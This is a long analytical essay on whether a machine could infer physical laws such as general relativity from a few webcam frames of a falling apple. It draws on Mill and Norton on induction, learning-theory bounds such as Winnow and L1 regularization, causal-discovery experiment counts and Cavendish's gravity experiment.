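Gravity between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart accelerates each apple at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's essay gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which is roughly the force in newtons, before dividing by the apple's mass. Left alone in empty space, the apples would meet after a little over a day, not the five days titotal gives. The corrected acceleration is 13 times larger, but its effect is still far too small for a webcam to detect. During our fall the gap between the apples closes by about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, a twentieth of the width of a hydrogen atom, and it would take about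 3 × 10¹⁶ falls for that change to equal one standard error.

titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times the gravitational attraction between two apples. The observer cannot count on the breeze to average out, because two apples close together change the flow of air between them, which may make them drift towards each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but only with an apparatus built for the purpose.

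titotal is right that the video cannot reveal the attraction. It is less clear that the video counts against it. Newton's law leaves the constant G open, and parallel falls rule out only values more than about 200 million times the real one. A machine that expected a strong attraction would have to lower its estimate of G. One with no such expectation would learn very little, particularly as it has no way of seeing how heavy the apples are.

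### Spaceships, hidden planets and animations

The video shows apples accelerating downwards, and titotal lists several things besides a planet's gravity that could cause this. The camera might be aboard a spaceship with its engines on. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or some unseen property like electric charge might be responsible. Perhaps objects simply accelerate unless something stops them.

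The spaceship is a good objection, and the numbers above show how good. In a ship with steady thrust the apparent pull is the same at every height, so telling it from a planet means detecting those 50 nanometres. (Einstein made the likeness between gravity and acceleration a premise of his theory, so the same ambiguity that blocks Newton's law is a hint of general relativity to someone inclined to take it that way.)

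titotal also argues that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against a planet, since the observer must imagine an off-screen object some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view. This is weaker than it looks. If simplicity means description length, a huge number costs little as long as it is easy to write down, and the exponent 25 takes five bits. A universe that extends beyond the edge of the picture is hardly an extravagant assumption either. The planet's real handicap is that it does no work. "Things here accelerate downwards at a constant rate" predicts the same frames and is shorter.

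Something similar applies to the form of the force. titotal asks why a machine should prefer an inverse square to an inverse cube, or to a force that ignores distance. A commenter on titotal's essay replied that the inverse square is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of its radius. titotal agreed that this makes the law worth considering, but asked where the frames show that gravity varies with distance at all. The frames don't show this. The commenter's argument is a reason to rank the inverse square high among candidate laws, but it isn't evidence for the law.

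titotal reveals that the apple and grass pictured in the essay are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so any physics a programmer could write is a candidate. Another commenter added that the machine might be watching an animation that follows no physics.

Thozhiyoor and colleagues asked several AI video generators to continue a picture of a ball about to drop, then measured the ball's acceleration. The averages ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. Speeding the videos up did not correct this, because the error varied from scene to scene. When two balls fell together from different heights, most of the generators gave them different accelerations. A machine that treated one of these clips as real footage would be looking for a physical law that the clip does not follow.

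Defenders replied that a simulation detailed enough to show a convincing apple is more complicated than the laws of physics, and that real apples need chemistry, nuclear reactions and a finite speed of light. The first point is somewhat persuasive. A program that draws one apple has to store its shape and colouring, and a machine designed to favour short descriptions might look for the world in which somebody made the picture. But this would not help it learn about gravity from the fall, because the motion of an animated apple is evidence about the animator's choices.

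### Whether the theory is under consideration

Yudkowsky can reply that he claimed only that the machine would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The measurement counts don't contradict this, but they do limit how much the video can have contributed. Measuring the apple's position at the end of the fall with an error of one millimetre provides, on average, about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ bits of evidence for distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's. If general relativity takes 500 more bits to state, as in the previous section's example, it would take more than 10²⁸ such measurements to make up the difference. Seeing three frames therefore has practically no effect on how the machine ranks the two theories.

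The third frame can still make both theories more probable, because it makes any theory in which an unsupported apple hangs in the air or drifts at a steady speed less probable. That may be enough for the machine to consider theories of gravity, and it is the best argument for Yudkowsky's wording. But the frame supports the simple rule of constant acceleration just as much.

titotal sees no reason to consider general relativity at all while simpler theories account for everything in the frames, and notes what it took to establish the theory: precise observations of Mercury over centuries and photographs of stars near the Sun during an eclipse. (The unexplained part of Mercury's motion is 43 arcseconds a century, an arcsecond being 1/3,600 of a degree. titotal's figure of 38 matches an estimate from 1859 that astronomers later revised.)

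A commenter objected that this treats Newton's theory as the default. They argued that both theories predict an inverse-square force to a close approximation, so even seeing that force would not favour Newton's, and that Einstein's equation is only one line long for a mind used to curved geometry. titotal answered that Newton's formula has far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use a constant downward force instead of either theory. The commenter replied that titotal was confusing a law that is easy to compute with one that is short to state. This is fair, because Solomonoff induction counts the length of a program and ignores its running time. But the constant force is also the shortest to state, so the correction doesn't help relativity here.

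By the end of the exchange, the two nearly agreed. titotal accepted that general relativity might be the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations, but not of three video frames. The commenter explicitly declined to defend the claim about three frames.

### What shadows, colours and reflections add

Most of the picture records how light behaves rather than how the apple falls. Einstein came to relativity through the theory of light, so the machine might do better to study the shadows. Commenters under *That Alien Message* suggested many such clues. Drops of water on a falling rock bend light, the blue of the sky depends on how air scatters it, and a flare in the lens might serve as a crude spectrometer, a device that separates light by wavelength. One commenter sketched a route to relativity that starts by guessing that electric charges attract or repel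 by an inverse-square law, then assumes that the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady motion, and derives magnetism.

The webcam discards much of the information this would require. It records only a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and very different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same three values. Pure yellow light, for example, may look identical to a blend of red and green. titotal concludes that nobody can rebuild a spectrum from three points, which is correct for a single pixel. But a lens or a water drop that spreads white light into coloured fringes provides more information, and a very capable machine might learn a good deal about refraction from it, perhaps enough to suspect that light is a wave. titotal agreed that with a proper spectrograph, the machine could also guess that light comes in discrete packets.

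Relativity is harder to infer. The commenter acknowledges that the assumption about observers in steady motion leaves two possibilities: the physics of Galileo and Newton, which has no universal speed limit, and Einstein's, which has one. To choose between them by observation, the machine would need some sign of that limit. Light travels 10,000 kilometres between webcam frames, so in any ordinary scene it appears to arrive instantly.

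A laser gravimeter can detect the delay as light travels from the falling reflector to the detector. The delay changes during the fall, which shifts the measured value of g by around 11 microgals. Baumann and colleagues confirmed the effect, but they stress that it depends only on light having a finite speed and does not test the foundations of special relativity. Astronomers learned in the 1670s that light takes time to travel, and for two centuries they fitted that fact into Newton's mechanics.

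## How many examples separate relevant features from irrelevant ones

A sharper camera would measure the fall more precisely, but the machine would still have to work out which features in the picture affect it. The apple is red, has a stalk and casts a shadow in all 14 frames, so the video is consistent with only red things falling. Most people would still conclude from this one apple that green apples fall too, though they would be much less willing to conclude that every apple has a stalk.

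The English philosopher John Stuart Mill puzzled over this difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist announces the properties of a new substance, we accept that they hold for every sample, even if the chemist has examined only one. If we hesitate, it is because we doubt that the chemist did the experiment properly. But we would believe a reliable witness who had caught a grey crow, even if every crow anyone else had seen was black. Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough, while "myriads of concurring instances" sometimes count for so little. He wrote that whoever could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

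David Hume asked what justifies induction at all, whereas Mill wanted to know what separates good inductions from bad ones. In *A Survey of Inductive Generalization* (2002), the philosopher of science John Norton says he thinks later theories of generalisation have not answered Mill's question either. Two inductions can be similar in form but differ greatly in strength, and Norton finds no systematic way to tell them apart in those theories.

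### Curie's few tenths of a gram

Norton's favourite example comes from Marie Curie's doctoral thesis of 1903. Curie reported that crystals of radium chloride look exactly like crystals of barium chloride. She had started with a few tenths of a gram, extracted from several tons of uranium ore residue, but her statement covered all radium chloride. Ten years later Ernest Rutherford repeated it for radium salts in general, without qualification.

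The pattern "some A are B, so all A are B" cannot explain why this inference was reasonable. Norton (2019) points out in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* that some radium chloride was also in Paris, and some samples weighed less than half a gram. Nobody would extend either fact to all radium chloride. A ban on generalising about places would block the inference about Paris, but it would also block the sensible inference that because all known kangaroos are native to Australia, all kangaroos are.

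Norton's explanation is that mineralogists had spent a century finding out which properties of crystals generalise. Crystals of one substance vary in shape, but each substance generally belongs to just one of six crystal systems, which differ in their symmetries. Norton calls this the weakened Haüy's principle, after René Just Haüy, a founder of crystallography. Given this principle, Curie only had to find out which of the six systems radium chloride belonged to. That takes at most 2.6 bits of information, which one good crystal can supply. She still took a risk, because some substances crystallise in more than one system, and radium chloride might have been one of them.

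Norton's material theory of induction extends this explanation to every case. It holds that facts about the particular subject make an induction good, and that no universal rule does. For example, past snowy winters are a good reason to expect more of them if the climate is stable, but a poor one if it is warming. Mill came close to this view in a footnote, where he remarked that an induction about the planets needs regularity only among the planets, and would still be good even if the weather were pure chance.

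### Knowing what matters without knowing the answer

*A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) describes a form for such background facts that a program can use. Suppose John's 1982 Ford Mustang is red and worth about $3,500, and Bob has a Mustang of the same year and design, with the same engine and in the same condition. Bob can infer that his car is worth about $3,500, but he can't infer that it is red. The cars are equally similar in both cases, so similarity does not explain why only the first inference is justified.

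Bob knows that make, model, design, engine, condition and year fix a car's price, and he knows of nothing similar for its colour. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. It states that one set of features fixes another, without giving the value. If F(x) stands for the relevant features of car x and G(x) for its price, the rule is that for any two cars x and y:

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

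This determination rule is weaker than a price list, which Bob could use without knowing about John's car. He can't use the rule until he hears at least one price. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) gives a simpler case, in which either every car leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pays a toll or none does. Anyone who believes this needs to watch only one car to learn which is true. Haüy's principle has the same form, apart from its exceptions, since it ties each substance to one crystal system without specifying which.

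A determination rule can also override similarity. In another of Davies and Russell's examples, a program must infer the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Its records include Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a shorter British woman. Giuseppe matches Jack on more features, but the program has a rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss), so it uses Jill's record and concludes that Jack's native language is English.

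A set of n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ possible combinations, and a learner with no idea how the combinations are related has to see a case of each. If a determination rule specifies that only d features are relevant, 2ᵈ cases are enough. For 20 features of which three matter, the number drops from 1,048,576 to eight. If the cases arrive at random and each of the eight kinds is equally common, the learner needs about 22 cases on average to see all eight kinds.

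Davies and Russell give the example from physics that initial conditions determine the outcome. A machine that began with this rule and saw an apple fall could predict that an identical apple, dropped in the same way, would fall in the same way. It could still predict little about an apple of a different colour, because colour counts as part of the initial conditions until something shows that it is irrelevant.

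### When nobody has named the features

Suppose a learner knows that three of 100 yes-or-no features determine the answer to a yes-or-no question, but not which three. There are 161,700 ways to choose them. Three features have eight combinations, and a rule must answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules for every choice. The learner starts with about 41.4 million hypotheses, drops every one that gets an example wrong, and then picks any that remains.

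How many examples make this safe? Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. It gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is itself less than e^(−εm). If the list has |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, the learner needs

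m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ln is the natural logarithm. For an error rate of 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The two logarithms are 17.5 and 3.0, so about 205 examples are enough.

A learner who already knew which three features mattered would have only 256 hypotheses and need about 85 examples. Finding the features accounts for the other 120. Irrelevant features add little to the total. With a million features instead of 100, the bound rises only to about 480. For the 307,200 pixels of a webcam frame, it would be about 450 if each pixel were either light or dark. Each relevant feature adds far more, because it doubles the number of combinations a rule has to cover. If ten of the 100 features mattered, the learner would need about 7,400 examples.

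A learner that assumes nothing about how many features matter and treats all possible rules alike has 2^(2¹⁰⁰) rules to consider. The formula gives a requirement of about 9 × 10³⁰ examples, seven times the number of combinations that exist. The actual requirement is lower but still impractical. This learner can infer nothing about unseen combinations from those it has seen, so it will get half of the unseen ones wrong. If all combinations are equally common, it must see 80 per cent of them before its error rate falls to 10 per cent.

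The learner doesn't need to know that exactly three features matter. It can give each possible number of relevant features, from none to 100, the same prior probability and divide that probability equally among the rules with that many relevant features. If it then picks the most probable rule that fits the examples, it needs about 250 of them instead of 205. Such a preference for one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well is called an inductive bias. Learning here depends almost entirely on this bias, since the same 250 examples would not help the learner that treats all rules alike.

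The bound holds only under certain conditions, which Norton could fairly call facts about the subject. The right rule must be on the list, the answers must be free of errors, and the examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later. The bound also limits only the error rate, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the right features. If every red apple in the sample has a stalk and every green one lacks it, a rule about redness and a rule about stalks fit equally well. More apples of the same two kinds won't separate the rules, but someone who can choose the next example could pull the stalk off a red apple to test which rule holds.

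The conditions also explain why 14 frames of one fall don't count as 14 examples. The apple's height changes from frame to frame but its colour stays the same, so the whole video is a single example for judging whether colour matters.

### Winnow

A learner can check 41 million hypotheses one by one, but if ten features out of 10,000 mattered, there would be too many to check. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) presents a method called Winnow that avoids listing the hypotheses. Winnow learns rules for which the answer is yes if at least one of k relevant features is present. For each case in turn, the learner sees the n features, predicts the answer, and then finds out whether it was right.

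Winnow keeps one weight for each feature, starting at 1. It adds up the weights of the features present and predicts yes if the total exceeds n/2. It changes weights only after a wrong prediction. If it wrongly predicts no, it doubles the weights of the features that were present. If it wrongly predicts yes, it sets those weights to zero.

The weight of a relevant feature never goes to zero, because whenever one is present the correct answer is yes. Every wrong "no" doubles the weight of at least one relevant feature. No weight can exceed n, since Winnow doubles weights only when their total is n/2 or less. Each relevant feature can therefore double at most log₂n times, and Winnow can wrongly predict no at most k × log₂n times. Each of these mistakes adds at most n/2 to the sum of all the weights, which starts at n, and each wrong "yes" removes more than n/2. The sum can't go below zero,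 so there can be at most two more wrong "yes" predictions than wrong "no" predictions. Altogether, Winnow makes at most

2k × log₂n + 2

mistakes. With three relevant features out of 100, that is 41 mistakes, and with three out of a million it is 121.

Littlestone compares this with the halving algorithm, which keeps a full list of hypotheses and predicts whatever most of them predict. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂ of the list's original length. If three of 100 features matter and the rules are of Winnow's kind, the limit is 17 mistakes. Winnow may make more than twice as many, but it stores 100 numbers instead of 161,700 rules and doesn't require the number of relevant features as an input.

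Winnow's guarantee limits the number of mistakes, which is not quite the same as limiting the number of examples. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the examples, and an adversary could repeat one easy example a thousand times before showing anything new. Littlestone notes that standard techniques can turn such a method into one that learns from a limited number of random examples.

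### Learners that cannot favour a single feature

Many common learners do much worse than Winnow when most features are irrelevant. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, compared two versions of logistic regression, a method that gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The L1 version penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 version penalises the sum of their squares. Ng proved that the number of examples L1 needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. L2 can need examples in proportion to the number of features, even when the right answer depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold.

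Ng also trained both versions on 100 examples in which a single feature mattered, and added irrelevant ones until there were 1,000 features in all. The L1 version's error rate stayed low, while the L2 version's rose towards 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

The difference comes from rotational invariance. Each example can be plotted as a point on a graph with one axis for each feature, say redness and weight. Rotating all the points about the origin replaces each feature with a mixture of redness and weight. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating the training points and the new case together never changes its prediction. Such a learner can't favour rules that use redness alone over rules that use a mixture, because a rotation turns one kind into the other.

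Suppose a rule gives one feature out of 100 a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. One rotated version of it gives every feature a weight of 0.1. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the L2 penalty is the same for both rules. The absolute weights add up to 1 for the first rule and 10 for the second, so the L1 penalty is ten times larger for the second. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves more generally that if the inputs have no preferred direction, a rotationally invariant learner has the same expected error on every rotated version of a problem. Such a learner therefore gains nothing when the answer depends on only one feature.

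Extra data reduces a rotationally invariant learner's error but doesn't remove its disadvantage. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied cases with more examples than features, where the features determine only the probability of a yes. A learner trained on the exact probabilities can recover the rule perfectly, whether or not it is rotationally invariant. But if a rotationally invariant learner is trained only on the yes-or-no outcomes, its excess error is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. Another learner can reduce this to an amount proportional to s × log d / n, where s is the number of relevant features. For three relevant features out of 1,000, these formulas give 999/n and about 21/n, ignoring constant factors.

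The better learner in Ghosh and colleagues' proof differs from an ordinary one only in that it stores each weight as the product of two numbers and adjusts those numbers instead of the weight. If the two numbers start out equal, the weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so useful weights grow increasingly fast, much as they do in Winnow, while the rest stay small.

Ng's list of rotationally invariant learners includes neural networks, provided their starting weights favour no direction. A network already trained on other data doesn't meet that condition, so the result doesn't show that it would need as many examples to learn a new problem.

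No bias helps on every problem (the no-free-lunch theorem), and a preference for few features helps only if the law can be written in terms of a few of the features the learner is given. A falling apple obeys a short rule in terms of height and time, but a webcam records pixels, and information about the apple's height is spread over thousands of them. A learner that looked for three important pixels would miss the rule. Udrescu and Tegmark's program dealt with this by first searching for coordinates in which the motion looked simple.

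### Where the background facts come from

One objection to Norton's theory is that the background facts that justify an induction were themselves learned by induction, and those earlier inductions also need justifying. Haüy's principle, for example, is a generalisation that mineralogists learned from crystals.

Mill answered that "we make experience its own test". He asked why people should find a report of black swans easier to believe than Pliny's report of men with heads below their shoulders, when they had seen neither. The reason is that people also know from experience that animals vary more in colour than in the arrangement of their organs. This broad generalisation about animals corrects the narrow one that all swans are white. Mill accepted that this process needs a starting point. People knew that water drowns and food nourishes long before anyone had a scientific method, and he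 thought nobody could have devised one without trusting some such beliefs.

Davies describes how one might calculate such a background fact. Someone on a desert island sees a green bird of an unknown species and wonders whether the next one will be green. Suppose they know ten other species. In each of nine species, all the birds have the same colour, while in the tenth, two birds match only one time in five. The chance that two birds of the same species match, averaged over the ten species, is 92 per cent, which is a reasonable estimate for the new species. But if nine out of ten birds the person had seen belonged to the variable species, averaging over individual birds would give only about 20 per cent, because nearly all same-species pairs would come from that species.

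People can learn from instances which features generalise, then use that knowledge to draw conclusions from a single case. The single case then seems to contribute more than it does. Curie needed only a few tenths of a gram because other people had already examined a great many crystals. Similarly, a learner that has correctly found the three relevant features out of 100 needs only 85 examples, instead of 205, for a second problem involving the same three, because it has already done the search.

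Norton's account of why Curie's inference was good still stands despite the objection, because he holds that a fact can justify an inference whether or not anyone knows it, just as a deduction can be valid for someone who has never studied logic. But this is little help to someone deciding what to infer, who must rely on their beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs need evidence too. Even Davies's calculation assumes that unknown species resemble known ones in how much their colours vary, and the ten known species can't establish that by themselves.

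The person on the island has at least seen other birds, but if the machine at the webcam has seen only one apple fall, it has no other cases from which to learn that colour rarely affects how things move. It can ignore the colour only if its designers gave it that knowledge or a bias with the same effect.

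## How many experiments it takes to find causes

Seeing more apples would help the machine learn that colour doesn't matter, but a feature can predict a fall without causing it. Suppose a lamp to one side makes the apple's shadow slide across the floor as the apple drops. A learner given only the positions of the apple and the shadow can predict either position from the other. Someone in the room could soon find out which controls which, because catching the apple stops the shadow, but washing out the shadow with a second lamp doesn't stop the apple.

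### Three explanations of one correlation

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) gives the example that countries with more breeding pairs of storks also have more births. Large countries having more of both is a likelier explanation than storks bringing babies or babies attracting storks.

It may not be possible to choose between these explanations from the numbers alone. Suppose two quantities, A and B, each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The table gives three ways this could come about. In it, "noise" stands for independent Gaussian disturbances of a suitable size, and C is a hidden common cause with a variance of 1.

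| Explanation | Equations | Average B if someone sets A to 2 | Average A if someone sets B to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | B = 0.6A + noise | 1.2 | 0 |
| B causes A | A = 0.6B + noise | 0 | 1.2 |
| C causes both | A = 0.775C + noise, B = 0.775C + noise | 0 | 0 |

When A happens to be 2 in the passive data, B averages 1.2 under all three explanations. The explanations also imply the same values for every other pattern in that data, so a million more pairs would not help to choose between them, just as more frames could not separate two programs that print the same pixels. Ni (2026) makes the same point about causal explanations in general in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*.

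The last two columns do separate them because they show the results of an intervention, which means setting a variable's value from outside instead of only observing it. By Mooij and colleagues' definition, A causes B if setting A to different values changes the probabilities for B.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A cause is direct if changing it would change the effect even with all the other variables in the graph held fixed. For example, fire makes smoke and smoke sets off an alarm, so the graph is fire → smoke → alarm. It has no arrow from fire to alarm because fire without smoke would not set off this alarm.

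A missing arrow between two variables shows up in passive data as an independence. If fire sets off the alarm only through smoke, then among kitchens with equal amounts of smoke, the alarm rings no more often in those with a fire. Fire and alarm are then independent given smoke. They would also be independent given smoke if smoke caused both, or if alarms caused smoke and smoke caused fires. Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class, and no test of independence can tell them apart.

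Two arrows that meet at one variable produce a different pattern in the data, which Mooij and colleagues illustrate with a car mechanic. Across all cars, a flat battery and a broken starter motor are unrelated. But the mechanic sees only cars that won't start, and if one of them has a good battery, its starter is probably broken. Selecting cases by a common effect makes its causes look related. This can mislead someone who doesn't know about the selection, but it also lets someone with data on all the cars work out which way the arrows point.

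*N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 possible loop-free graphs of three variables into 11 classes, each made up of graphs that passive data cannot tell apart. Only four graphs can be identified from passive data, because each is alone in its class. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every variable is directly connected to every other, and passive data give no information about the direction of any arrow in them. With ten variables, the corresponding class has 3,628,800 members.

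### What an intervention adds

When an experimenter sets a variable, its usual causes no longer affect it. On the graph, this removes every arrow into that variable and leaves the rest in place. If someone tosses a coin to decide which kitchens to fill with smoke from a machine, the smoke will set off alarms but won't change the number of fires. Of the three graphs that passive data could not distinguish, only fire → smoke → alarm predicts this.

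No hidden common cause can influence how the coin lands. In the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher recommended assigning treatments at random for this reason. But randomising also means that the machine controls the smoke, so the experiment provides no information about what usually produces it.

Mill had described a version of this reasoning without the coin. His method of difference compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it doesn't, where the two have "every circumstance in common save one". He concludes that the one differing circumstance is the effect of what happened, its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause. He had to include "effect" because the difference could have resulted from what happened, unless an experimenter introduced it on purpose.

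Ducheyne's *J.S. Mill's Canons of Induction* describes how Mill became increasingly aware that real cases seldom meet these conditions. Natural events are so complicated that two rarely differ in only one respect. Randomising makes the requirement easier to meet, because the two groups may differ in many ways as long as the differences are unrelated to the coin flip and so average out over enough trials.

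Ducheyne also points out that the method of difference cannot identify causes that nobody can remove. Suppose someone cuts the stalk of one apple but not its neighbour's, and only the first apple falls. The comparison shows that the cut is part of the cause, but it cannot show that the Earth is too, because the Earth is below both apples.

### Counting the experiments

One way to find every arrow in a graph is to test each pair of variables while holding all the others fixed, and to repeat the test for every combination of values the others can take. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that this could take at least 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each, but they prove that nine are enough. For any number of variables N above two, N − 1 experiments are enough if each one randomises a single variable, and in the worst case no fewer will do.

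The proof combines passive and experimental information. Independences among the variables that an experiment doesn't randomise show which of them are directly connected. Randomising a variable shows which way its connections point, since the neighbours that respond are its effects and the rest are its causes. After N − 1 experiments, only one variable has never been randomised, so every connection has had at least one end randomised and its direction is known. After N − 2, a connection between the last two variables could still point either way.

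Finding the causal relations among 100 variables can take 99 experiments if each experiment randomises only one variable. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) show in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that seven are enough if each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently. For N variables, the number needed is log₂N, rounded down, plus one.

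The proof repeatedly splits the variables in half. An equivalent method is to number the variables from 0 to 99 and write each number with seven binary digits. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. If the second variable responds directly, the arrow runs from the first to the second. If it doesn't, the arrow may point the other way or there may be no arrow. Another of the seven experiments distinguishes these cases, either by randomising only the second variable or by leaving both alone and showing whether they are connected.

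This would fail only for variable 127, whose binary digits are all 1, because every experiment would randomise it, so 128 variables need an eighth experiment. The method also requires setting about half the variables at once. If an experimenter can set only two at a time, 74 experiments are enough for 100 variables.

### What the count leaves out

Seven experiments can settle all 4,950 pairs only if each experiment includes enough trials to find every independence without error. Eberhardt and colleagues describe their bounds as "combinatorial rather than statistical". With real data, detecting a correlation of 0.1 at five standard errors takes about 2,500 trials, and detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 250,000. Checking whether two variables remain related when ten yes-or-no variables are held fixed divides the trials into as many as 1,024 groups, many of them small. Someone must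 also have already chosen the 100 variables and be able to set them.

The theorems assume that no two effects cancel exactly, as they would if a drug raised blood pressure by one route and lowered it equally by another. They also assume that there is no feedback and that there are no hidden common causes. Randomising X can still show whether X affects Z when there are hidden common causes, but it is harder to find out whether the effect is direct.

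In 2005 Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments would always be enough to find the causal structure among N variables, even with hidden causes. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) gives a counterexample. X affects Y and Y affects Z, while one hidden cause affects both X and Z and another affects both Y and Z. Single-variable experiments can't determine whether X also affects Z directly. Setting X changes Z either way, because X affects Z through Y. Comparing only cases with the same Y doesn't help, because Y is a common effect of X and a hidden cause of Z, so X and that hidden cause are correlated among those cases. Setting Y leaves X and Z correlated either way, and setting Z removes any direct effect of X on Z. An experiment that sets both X and Y can settle whether the direct effect exists. With 100 variables and no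 further assumptions, the worst case requires an experiment that sets 99 of them at once.

Single-variable experiments can be enough if we assume a form for the law. Suppose all effects are linear, so that each unit of a cause adds the same amount to its effect. If experiments show that a unit of X adds 0.5 to Y and a unit of Y adds 0.4 to Z, then each unit of X adds 0.2 to Z through Y. If a unit of X adds 0.5 to Z in total, the other 0.3 must be direct. Eberhardt reports that for linear systems, single-variable experiments can recover the whole graph even when there are hidden causes and feedback.

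### Reading direction from passive data

Under stronger assumptions, no experiment is needed. In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which finds the direction of every arrow from passive data. It assumes linear effects, no loops, no hidden common causes, and independent, non-Gaussian noise.

Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and Y is X plus a noise term with the same range. If we predict Y from X, the errors range from −1 to 1 whatever the value of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight-line prediction is Y/2. When Y is 0, X may be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the error can be as large as 1. When Y is 2, X must be exactly 1, so there is no error. The size of the errors depends on Y, which shows that Y is not the cause.

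With Gaussian noise this difference disappears, and the errors are equally spread out in both directions, as in the first two rows of the table above. Ni traces this to a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich: if two sums that share independent noise terms are independent, the shared terms must be Gaussian.

Additive-noise models assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. The function can be curved, and a curve usually reveals the direction of causation even when the noise is Gaussian. The program fits a curve in each direction and picks the direction in which the errors depend less on the supposed cause. Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 100 real pairs of variables with known answers, such as the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. They assumed that one variable in each pair caused the other, with no hidden common cause. One of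 the best methods was right 63 per cent of the time, with an uncertainty of 10 points, where guessing would score 50.

Confidence in such an arrow depends on how well the assumptions are supported. Disturbances that add up from many small sources tend towards a Gaussian distribution, for which LiNGAM fails, and *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) warns that a departure from Gaussian noise may be undetectable. The basic argument also fails when a hidden common cause adds variation to both variables. Ni also describes a method that works with Gaussian noise if every noise term has the same variance. In a two-variable graph, the variable with the smaller variance is then the cause, but recording one variable in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and can reverse the answer.

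Video also shows the order of events, which rules out some causal directions. For example, thunder cannot cause the flash that comes before it. But the order alone doesn't show that the flash causes the thunder, and in fact an electrical discharge causes both.

### Cavendish's lead weights

Nobody can remove the Earth, so an experiment on gravity has to move a smaller mass. In *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798), Cavendish describes doing this with an apparatus that John Michell had designed. A six-foot wooden arm hung level from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball at each end. Cavendish could bring a 158-kilogram lead weight close to each ball, first on one side and then on the other, positioning the two weights so that they both turned the arm in the same direction.

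The Earth pulls the balls straight down, so it doesn't turn the arm, while even a very weak sideways force twists the wire. The attraction between each weight and its ball was about one 50-millionth of the ball's own weight. With the stiffer of the two wires Cavendish used, this was enough to move the end of the arm by about four millimetres, or roughly a fifth of a degree. (titotal gives the rotation as a 50-millionth of a degree, which seems to confuse the angle with the ratio of the forces.)

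The lead weights would have been little use without the balance. If one of them stood 22 centimetres from our falling apple, the apple would move sideways by at most about 20 nanometres before it landed. By the measurement rule for falling apples, a webcam would need to record around two billion falls to bring the standard error down to the size of that movement.

Cavendish expected warm air to be the worst source of error, so he kept the room shut, read the scale through telescopes and moved the weights from outside with a cord. The arm still drifted for up to an hour after he moved the weights. He tested the possible causes one at a time. To see whether the wire was slowly giving way, he kept it twisted for two or three hours and then released it, but he found no lasting change. To test for magnetism, he replaced the lead weights with magnets and turned them round, and the arm stayed where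 it was. Then he put lamps under the lead weights and warmed them until they just stopped feeling cool to the touch. Within half an hour the arm had moved 14 divisions of its scale instead of the usual three or so. The warm lead was heating one side of the case and setting the air inside in motion. When he cooled the weights with ice, the drift reversed.

His final figure for the density of the Earth was 5.48 times that of water, within about one per cent of the modern value. He calculated it by comparing the pull of lead a few inches away with the pull of the Earth, whose centre is thousands of miles away. To make this comparison, he assumed the inverse-square law. The experiment measured the strength of gravity and was not designed to find the form of the law.

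A webcam could have filmed the arm's four-millimetre movement, but nothing like this arrangement occurs in everyday scenes. Friction holds objects on a table in place, and a hanging lamp sways in every draught. When an object heavy enough for its gravity to matter arrives, people, warmth and moving air usually come with it, and all of these have larger effects than its gravity. More footage of such scenes would not separate these causes, because they would still occur together.

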